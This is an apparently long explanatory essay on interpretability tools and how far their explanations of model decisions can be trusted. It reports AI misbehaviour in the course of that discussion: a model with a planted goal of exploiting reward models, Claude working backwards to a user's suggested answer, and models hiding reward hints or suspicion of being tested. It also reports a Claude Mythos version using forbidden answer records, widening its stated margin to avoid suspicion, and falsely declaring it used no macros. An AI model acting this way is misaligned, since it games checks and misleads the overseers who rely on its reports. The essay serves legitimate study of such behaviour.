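The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model performed two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut. Anthropic's summary for general readers said the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The experiment supports the claim that the model combined facts but doesn't rule out that memory also contributed.

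### How much of the model does a graph cover?

Tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for a newer model, so it is unclear whether that share has risen. There is more evidence about why tracing fails.

Without the error terms, the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. This widely quoted figure is for the small model, not Claude. The test was hard because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. But the substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku was probably a worse copy, since its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model's substitute.

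*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a substitute for a model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with it on 98.7% of tokens in the study's own task prompts. This doesn't show that substitutes have improved from 50% to 98.7% on varied text. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses the replacement score, roughly the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt rather than to error terms. Its new design averaged 0.617 over 100 prompts, compared with 0.577 for a design that handles each layer separately. Even with the new design, more than a third of the influence came from error terms.

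Error terms can hide the most important part of a circuit. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the refusal because almost every point on the scrambled words was an error term. Unusual inputs like this are often the ones a safety team most wants to understand. Lindsey and colleagues warned that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

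The 2025 graphs show what information attention moved between words, but not why. Claude was asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, and correctly answered B. The graph showed that Claude had drawn on the text around option B, but not how it knew that B was right.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found part of the answer in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Some attention heads, the separate units within an attention module, attended to features that mark a correct answer. The researchers could change Claude's choice by moving those features to other options. But error terms still obscured how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

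Kamath and colleagues also used the new method to study how Claude confirms that a banana is yellow. They found that some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they clashed. They found no clear evidence that Claude recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the one in the question, though that would be a reasonable guess.

Other researchers have extended tracing to attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces a method that finds what causes each head to attend where it does, using a single run of the model and no substitute. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, describes replacing both the attention units and the MLP blocks of GPT-2, a small, old model. But fixed attention patterns remain common, including in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language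 Models* (2026).

Tracing a circuit takes human time. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that a trained person could often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, with more time needed for testing. Those estimates applied when the method worked, and the prompts were short. In 2026, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph. A bank that refuses a thousand applications a month could not have people trace the circuit behind each refusal.

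Better substitutes may matter less if researchers can use the model's own neurons, as Tigges and colleagues propose, though they would still need to explain attention. Anthropic's priorities have also changed. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the company's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but had shifted over the previous year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months.

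### Different steps, same answer

A graph with no error terms and a full account of attention could still describe the wrong steps, because different circuits can produce identical outputs. Suppose a bank's network flags an application for a manual check when exactly one of two documents shows that the applicant has a job. Call the payslip A and the tax record B. The flag is the exclusive-or of A and B, and a network could compute it in either of these ways:

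- Circuit 1: (A or B) and not (A and B)
- Circuit 2: (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | Circuit 1: A or B | Circuit 1: A and B | Circuit 2: A and not B | Circuit 2: B and not A | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The two circuits give the same outputs, and examining their parts might not reveal a difference either. For an applicant with only a payslip, each circuit has one active part and one inactive part, and switching off the active part removes the flag in both.

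Switching on the inactive part does distinguish the two circuits, because it removes the flag only in Circuit 1. But attribution graphs normally show only active features, so a researcher would have to think of testing something that wasn't on the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they met it when studying why Claude invents answers. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, which other features suppress when it recognises a famous name. To explain an invented answer, researchers have to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

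If a bank wanted to stop flagging people who have only a tax record, its engineers could remove the part of Circuit 2 that detects those people, but Circuit 1 has no such part.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations of networks small enough to check every candidate. In one network trained on exclusive-or, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the outputs perfectly, with more than 500 possible readings per circuit on average. One circuit can have several readings because the researcher decides what a high activation means. For example, a unit that is high when A or B is true computes "A or B" if high means yes, but "neither A nor B" if low means yes.

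Some explanations are still better than others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation should describe the network's own computation, and that a faithful one must match the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. That standard would rule out many candidates, including one of the two circuits above if researchers could identify its parts. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer may be satisfied with any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and shows how to change it. But someone who says publicly that researchers know why the network raised a flag is usually claiming that they know the steps it actually took.

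In one known case, the substitute model used in circuit tracing may take different steps from the original model. Given a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then names Copenhagen, a layer-by-layer substitute showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating one another across many layers. A cross-layer substitute gathered the Copenhagen features into the first layer, which made the graph easier to read. If the original model reinforces the two ideas step by step, as the layer-by-layer version suggests, the easier graph misrepresents how the model works.

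### Interventions that mislead

The main safeguard against such errors is to intervene in the original model, and on average the graphs pass this test. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original, the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effects. They also changed features in both the original and the corrected substitute. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

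Lindsey and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse. They usually changed whole groups of features, held the attention patterns fixed, and reported the range of layers where the change had the most effect. Some of the agreement between the traced circuit and these tests is automatic, because the procedure prevents certain side effects. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as when its answer becomes "Sacramento".

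Even a change in the output can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that an intervention can work by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a bank's network calculates a penalty for changes of address from three activations. The first and third both equal the number of moves, and the second is always zero. The penalty is

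penalty = third + 2 × second

An applicant who has moved three times produces activations of 3, 0 and 3, and a penalty of 3. A researcher notices that the first two activations always add up to the number of moves, and suspects that the network uses their sum. She lowers each of the two by 1, which reduces their sum from 3 to 1 and leaves activations of 2, −1 and 3. The penalty falls to 3 − 2 = 1, the same as for an applicant who has moved once.

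Her theory is wrong, even though the test seems to confirm it. The network normally uses the third activation, which she didn't change. Her intervention worked by giving the second activation a value it never has in practice.

In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also reject explanations that most researchers consider sensible. They attributed the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but the arithmetic of the example still holds. Researchers can guard against the problem by checking whether each part they changed normally varies with the input and affects the output.

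Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps researchers change it. An earlier technique had identified the layers that seemed to store a fact, such as where a landmark is. Its results gave almost no indication of which layer would be best to edit, and researchers could often change the fact by editing a different layer.

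Later work by Shone and Dunlap offers a possible reason. They found that models recall facts through several paths, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. An edit in one place could therefore override information stored in another. If so, researchers can't infer where a model stored a fact from where an edit succeeds, or the reverse.

### Does a part keep its role in another prompt?

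Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied a stricter test to attention heads in three models with 7–8 billion parameters. The heads had already passed the usual checks: removing them damaged one kind of task, their activations contained readable information about it, and restoring the original activations often repaired most of the damage. The stricter test was to move a head's activation into a prompt for a different operation.

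In one case, removing a group of heads made the model Qwen worse at adding and subtracting times, and restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from the removal. But this head seemed to carry general information about the prompt rather than the specific operation to perform. Moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the score for the addition answer by 1.21 on a logarithmic scale. The score rose more, by 1.34, in a control where both prompts used the same operation.

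None of the heads he tested transferred an operation cleanly. However, he ran the full test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and he notes that other parts of the models might carry a transferable instruction. His method detected a known transferable instruction when the prompt left the task unclear, but not when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, so the negative results don't prove that there was nothing to find.

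The California swap comes closer to passing. Inserting features from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt produced the answer that the features' names predicted. A further check, based on Quirke's controls, would be to insert the same features into a question about the state's largest city. If the model answered "Los Angeles", that would show that the features represent California and not just the word "Sacramento".

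### From one prompt to a type of decision

An attribution graph depends on one prompt's attention patterns, error terms and active features. On another prompt, the model may reach the same answer by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them, although many features seemed to represent saying "during". In the poetry study, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems. The model may not have planned in the rest, or the substitute model may have lacked the relevant features.

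The model with a planted hidden objective is a clearer example. Its trainers had given it the goal of getting high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training, by exploiting their supposed preferences. One of these was for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for those preferences, the probability that the model would begin such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. Another supposed preference was for chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate for soup. Suppressing the same features changed the answer to vegetables, but most of the influence towards chocolate came from other paths, probably because the trainers had rewarded chocolate recommendations directly. Someone who had traced only the poem would therefore have misjudged how the recipe advice arose.

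A model that accurately explains how it reached one answer may not do so for the next. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the traced circuit. But when a user asked for the cosine of 23,423 and suggested an answer, Claude worked backwards from the suggestion and wrote steps that would lead to it.

Researchers would prefer a circuit that holds for every prompt. They can calculate fixed connections between features, but many of these have no effect because they link features that are never active together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies how to separate the useful connections from the rest, using a very small model with a single layer.

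The most successful general account concerns two-digit addition. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, recorded when each feature was active, and found connections that made sense across the whole set. Seeing every case also exposed mistakes. For example, they had thought from text examples alone that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. No one can list every possible loan application, so similar mistakes there would be harder to notice.

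Researchers can use a trace of one prompt to decide what to test on others. After tracing the cosine answer, Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggestion and found that Claude's written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. In the square-root problem, Claude's reasoning reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. The results from these extra prompts support a broader claim than either graph could alone, but only about versions of these two problems.

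A bank could do the same after tracing the refusal of the woman with three changes of address. If analysts inferred from the graph that the network penalises house moves only in certain occupations, they could change both entries on a few thousand past applications and count how often the pattern held. The count would show how common the pattern was among the bank's applicants, whether or not the graph was right.

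## Can a tool that reports a model's thoughts in plain English be believed?

A trained person needs an hour or two to understand an attribution graph, but several newer tools give their results in words, which anyone can read in seconds. A loan officer who couldn't interpret a graph would understand the phrase "applicant probably in insecure work", which seems to explain why the network refused the woman with three changes of address. How far the officer should rely on that explanation depends on how the tool produced it.

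### What a model writes before it answers

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. To test how faithful it is, researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

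The test measures how often the model leaves out one known influence, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters of its written reasoning is false. A hint is so easy to use that the model can benefit from it without writing anything down. On a harder problem, the model may need the written steps to reach the answer. But the result does mean that a model's failure to mention a factor is weak evidence that the factor played no part. If a chatbot explains a refusal without mentioning the applicant's ethnicity, ethnicity may still have mattered.

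*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions showing that even numbers earned a reward. Without that line, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Small changes to the prompt altered this behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The test shows that a model's written output can leave out something that influenced its answer, but does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

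### Training one model to describe another

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes in another model's activations and describes them in words. Training one is difficult because nobody has a set of correct descriptions for it to learn from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the problem with a pair of models, both adapted from the one they want to study. The verbalizer receives a list of activations, *h*, and writes a few short passages. The reconstructor sees only those passages and tries to recover the original numbers. If its attempt is *ĥ*, the verbalizer's reward is essentially

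reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

so the verbalizer does best when its text lets the reconstructor get as close as possible. The pair is called a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Nothing in the reward requires readable English. The researchers therefore start both models on Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads various texts, and penalise the verbalizer for straying too far from that style. The finished NLAs for three Claude models recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

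Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that researchers can't directly check whether a description is accurate. It counts a description as good if the original activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about it. For example, a verbalizer might write "the applicant owns a boat" whenever the bank's network registers three changes of address. The reconstructor would learn to turn "boat" back into the right activations, and the pair would score perfectly even though the sentence is false.

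Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, came close to building such a system. They trained two natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. For one of them, the first stage of training used deliberately false descriptions written by Claude. Another Claude model then judged how many of the NLAs' claims were true of the text.

| Descriptions used at the start | Variation recovered | True claims before reward training | True claims after |
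|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false ones | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false descriptions still contained some accurate information, because Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to make everything up. That word matters a great deal for reconstruction. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each ordinary description, which is about the end of the text, recovered 67% of the variation.

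Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate than Zhang and Turner's small NLAs. They report that 64% of its claims about a text's theme hold up, compared with 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about details. But it recovers less of the variation (0.61) than the small NLAs do, so the reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether the sentences are true.

Fluent descriptions can be mostly wrong and still useful. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. But a judge that saw only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one example,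 the text stated the real name behind a stage name. The description gave three invented names, but it was right that the passage concerned somebody's real name.

A claim that the text doesn't support could still be true of the model, because the model may represent something the text never mentions. Safety teams want these claims most, but they are also the hardest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, because they found that recurring claims about the text were more often true. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training on reconstruction, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved.

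### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbalizer is itself a language model that has learned a lot about the world, so it can guess an answer without using the target model's activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods that preceded NLAs on questions about facts such as a country's currency. They compared the verbalizers with an ordinary copy of the same model that was given only the text. With Llama 3, the better method and the text-only copy both averaged 64%. With Ministral, the text-only copy scored 68% and the better method 61%. In further tests, when a verbalizer had learned facts that the target model hadn't, it often supplied them.

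This could easily mislead the bank. A verbalizer may have learned that people in insecure work tend to move often. It might then write "insecure work" for any application with three addresses, even if the bank's network had never linked frequent moves to insecure work.

NLAs have since passed a harder version of the test. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify facts such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. For almost all 32 wordings of the question, the model did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the documents. The activations seem to have contained information that the model couldn't report when asked. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a strong model should check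 what that model can infer from the same text before concluding that the readout revealed something new.

Bazzani and Mossing also returned to planted hints, the closest test of why a model gave an answer. They showed Qwen 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. Whenever Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked again to find out whether it had caused the error. A judge then tried to determine from an NLA description whether the mark was the cause. The judge's performance improved early in training, but neither longer training nor a better design raised it further. Bazzani and Mossing also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

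They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, readouts are seriously limited as explanations. Saying that the mark caused the error means that Qwen would have answered differently without it, and the researchers could find that out only by asking Qwen again without the mark.

### Editing a description

There is better evidence that the descriptions are related to what the model does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the couplet experiment on Opus 4.6, and the NLA descriptions again contained a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and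 the intended new rhyme appeared about half the time. Some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a similar change to the odd-number test by replacing "rewarded" with "penalized" in the descriptions. The model then gave more odd numbers, and the effect was larger than when they added a random direction. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it can't simply have prompted the model to produce a word from the new description. They conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the numbers added to the activations work like a new instruction. The activations influence the answer on either reading, but only the first justifies the word "belief".

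The NLAs also helped in a case where the researchers already knew the answer, because they had planted in the model a goal of exploiting reward models. AI agents that used an NLA could identify the root cause without seeing any of the training data, while sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help. The choice of layer mattered, because explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's habits but not the concept that connected them.

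Safety teams also use NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, though nobody knows whether it actually does. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, the descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten sets, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signal, which Šekrst and Geld point out would happen whether the signal tracked suspicion or how artificial the prompts looked.

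### The model that found the answer key

The best-known readout of this kind comes from an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the model was told not to read certain database records during a task because they contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing how it got it, and made its stated margin of error wider than necessary to avoid suspicion. The verbalizer's descriptions included "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth".

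Astral Codex Ten tells this story to show what verbalizers can do, and correctly stresses that the quoted phrases did not come from the model's chain of thought. But the model had also written in its chain of thought that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone who read that reasoning already had grounds for concern.

Sparse autoencoder features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active at the same point. Anthropic's interpretation is very plausible because the written remark, the features and the action itself all support it. But the readout adds less evidence than it seems to, because a verbalizer could have inferred a worry about appearances from the text that the activations already reflected. Anthropic's account also doesn't describe any experiment in which researchers altered the worry and checked whether the margin changed.

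In a second case, Mythos used macros (small programs) in a task that prohibited them, then added a line to its script declaring that it had used none. It wrote nothing about being graded, but the verbalizer described the line as a trick to mislead a checker. Anthropic says it did not test whether the hidden reasoning about a grader affected what the model did.

### Words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, doesn't use a second language model, so there is no verbalizer to make things up. It produces a ranked list of single words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a tiny change in each activation at one layer would alter the model's tendency to say a given word, either immediately or later in the text. They average these effects over a thousand prompts. Leaving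 out a rescaling step, the word's score is

score = v · h

where *h* is the list of activations and *v* is the list of average effects for that word. Suppose a layer has only two activations, currently 3 and 1. On average, raising the first by one makes "France" more likely by 2 units, and raising the second by one makes it less likely by 1. The score for "France" is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Repeating this for every word in the vocabulary gives the list.

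The average matters because a single prompt can create misleading links. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British writer on the Napoleonic Wars, who would link "enemy" to "France". That link largely disappears when averaged over many unrelated prompts.

The researchers then tested whether the listed words affected the answer. They gave Claude the incomplete sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and "spider" appeared in the lens, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" component of the activations with "ant" and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, similar swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

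The researchers found that swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, and it helps address the possible objection that the "ant" direction already contains a little of "6".

The researchers also applied the same swap to different questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent instead of France's. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the lens doesn't capture how the model represents small numbers.

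Another experiment shows that a word can appear in the lens without being the reason for an answer. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they made the same replacement and asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Only the replacement revealed that the word mattered for one task and not the other.

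The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the text produce very noisy estimates, which corrupt the average because the original method weights every position equally. Their new version sorts activations into groups, calculates the effects for each group separately, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It then filters out spurious words. Filtering can make a list look more sensible without making it more accurate, but in preliminary tests the new version found the unspoken middle steps more reliably.

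### A hidden space of thought

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that the lens can describe. It is the set of points formed by combining a small number of the word directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space is in the same activations as everything else in the model and accounts for at most 10% of their variation.

Press reports made the J-space sound more like a private room. Axios ran the headline *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), and Newsroom America summarised an MIT Technology Review report about a "hidden space" that influences the model's reasoning. The contents are hidden from users, but the lens finds them by looking for what the model is most ready to output. Most of what happens inside the model lies outside the J-space and is harder to put into words.

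Anthropic's publicity made a stronger claim than the paper about what happened when researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", whereas according to the paper's introduction, the model struggles with more complex forms of internal reasoning.

The paper also compares the J-space to the global workspace, a theory of the human brain in which information becomes conscious when many specialised processes can use it at once. This is a theory of access consciousness, which concerns the information a person can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the separate question of whether there is anything it is like to be Claude. They also list differences from the brain, such as the lack of recurrent loops within a single pass through the network. In *Does Claude possess a conscious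 global workspace* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe several close parallels, discuss their limits and propose further tests.

The coverage dropped some of this caution. Axios said the finding gave "fresh ammunition" to the debate about machine consciousness, and the law firm Paul, Weiss made a stronger claim in the title of a podcast episode, *Finding a precondition for consciousness*. A blog post, *J-Space* (2026), remarked that Anthropic seemed to have read Claude's thoughts yet again, but that this time the headlines said it had found consciousness.

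The swaps are good evidence that the concepts in the J-space affect Claude's answers, but they can't show that Claude experiences anything, because the answer would change from 8 to 6 either way. Inferring experience from the swaps requires a theory of consciousness, which the experiments don't test.

### Two questions for any readout

Suppose a vendor offers the bank a tool that reports "insecure work" when the network refuses the woman with three changes of address. The officer can ask whether anyone has tested the tool against known answers, even if she doesn't understand its design. The vendor could find past applications where changing one entry reverses the decision and others where the same change makes no difference, then check whether the tool can tell them apart. She should also ask how well a person or another model could do on the same test by reading only the form.

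She should also ask whether changing the pattern the tool reports changes the output. The vendor's engineers could weaken that pattern on this application, as they would to test a named feature, and compare the effect with that of equally large random changes. If the score doesn't change, the phrase may still describe something the network represented about the applicant, but the bank has no grounds for giving it as the reason in her letter.

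## What would a calibrated public claim look like?

A vendor could run both of those tests honestly and still oversell the results in its brochure, or undersell them by telling the bank that nobody really knows how neural networks work. A calibrated claim is no stronger and no weaker than its evidence supports. Knowing what interpretability researchers think they can currently establish helps in writing such a claim about a model's decisions. Several prominent groups have lowered their ambitions in the past two years.

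### What researchers say they can support

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse-engineering in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says that progress had been disappointing. Autoencoders still left large errors that showed no sign of going away, and networks often compensate when a researcher disables a part, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Most existing techniques also work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, such as how large models act as agents and reason at length.

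The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for harder problems on future ones. Its main example comes from Anthropic's usual pre-release safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour that goes against what the developers intend) had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction for recognising a test, then subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features worked no better than this simple method, and the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

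Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, drew the same lesson in a talk that week (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, 2025). He has been blunter in interviews. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. A forum post, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quotes him saying he doesn't see "a realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. This is a serious objection to relying on interpretability alone. A monitor that catches some deception is useful alongside other safeguards, but a company relying on it alone would need it to catch nearly everything.

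Anthropic's change of priorities a year later had more immediate causes. Lindsey says Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the company increasingly needs to find out why. He also expects that problems will become harder to catch by reading what models write, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. He lists "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" among the needs. Anthropic will therefore probably make more public statements about why a model did something, even though a full account of the mechanism is no longer its main goal.

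Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had already rejected that goal in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a leading model takes up terabytes, while an explanation people can grasp takes up about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built something far simpler. A short explanation also tends to leave out the rare cases, where many of the risks are. In one of the disappointments they list, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled a particular task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

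The argument from size is strong against a complete description of a model, but weaker against an explanation of one answer. One sentence can explain why a bus was late, even if the city's road network fills many maps. Hendrycks and Hiscott also go too far when they call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent", since the rhyme and Dallas experiments had appeared two months earlier. They do want researchers to work with models' internals, and recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, much as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

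All of these researchers would therefore accept a company's claim that changing something inside a model changed its behaviour under stated conditions. None of them thinks anyone can fully explain whatever a leading model does. Cammarata is more optimistic and writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though that would not by itself explain a decision.

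The pragmatic turn has critics. One commenter on the DeepMind post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that they expected to work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that keeping only the methods that beat simpler ones on a task will not necessarily preserve those that produce understanding. These critics disagree with DeepMind about what to work on next, but they do not say that researchers already have the deep understanding they want.

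### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Several kinds of evidence fall between full understanding and none. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts them using a ladder from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation. The ladder's rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

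Suppose the bank's analysts have found a pattern in its network that they call "insecure work". In past applications, the network refused 60% of applicants when the pattern was strong and 20% when it was weak. This association doesn't show that the pattern causes refusals, because the pattern could be a by-product of something else that lowers the score, such as low savings.

The analysts then weaken the pattern in 1,000 refused applications and run them again, and the network approves 400. This intervention shows that the pattern affects decisions about applicants like these. But the woman with three changes of address could be among the 400 approved or the 600 still refused. She is asking a counterfactual question, whether the network would have approved her application if the pattern had been weak and everything else about the application had stayed the same.

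| Rung | Typical methods | What the bank could say |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probes, lists of active features, maps of attention | The pattern is usually stronger in applications that the network refuses. |
| Intervention | Removing a part, steering, copying activations from one run into another | Weakening the pattern reversed 400 of 1,000 refusals. |
| Counterfactual | Tests of what would have happened in one particular case | Weakening the pattern would have reversed this refusal. |

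Joshi and colleagues put autoencoder features and their written descriptions on the lowest rung, and most circuit studies on the middle one. A plain-English readout also belongs on the lowest rung until someone changes the internal state it describes and observes the effect on the model's output.

Some researchers consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A network is easier to study than a person in one respect, because a bank can run the same application twice, once with a pattern inside the network weakened, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Analysts still have to decide what else to hold fixed, such as the attention patterns in a language model, and check that they haven't pushed the network into a state it never reaches in practice. Chatbots are harder to test this way because they often choose among likely words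 at random, so a second run might give a different answer even if nothing was changed.

Even if the refusal is reversed, the bank has found one reason for it, and there may be others. For example, removing the card debt from the application might also have reversed it.

### Wording that goes beyond the method

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how researchers word their claims. They gave each of 186 claims from 50 papers two scores, one for the rung its method can reach and one for the rung its wording implies. Of the 185 claims they could compare, 53.5% had wording that implied a higher rung than the method could reach. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because researchers had intervened on some parts of a model and then called them "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be no other. 12.4% of claims were two rungs too high, typically because a probe could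 detect a concept in the activations and the paper said that the model "encodes" it.

Circuit studies had the highest average rate of overstatement, at 64%, and applied studies the lowest, at 35%. Claims in abstracts were no worse than claims elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement.
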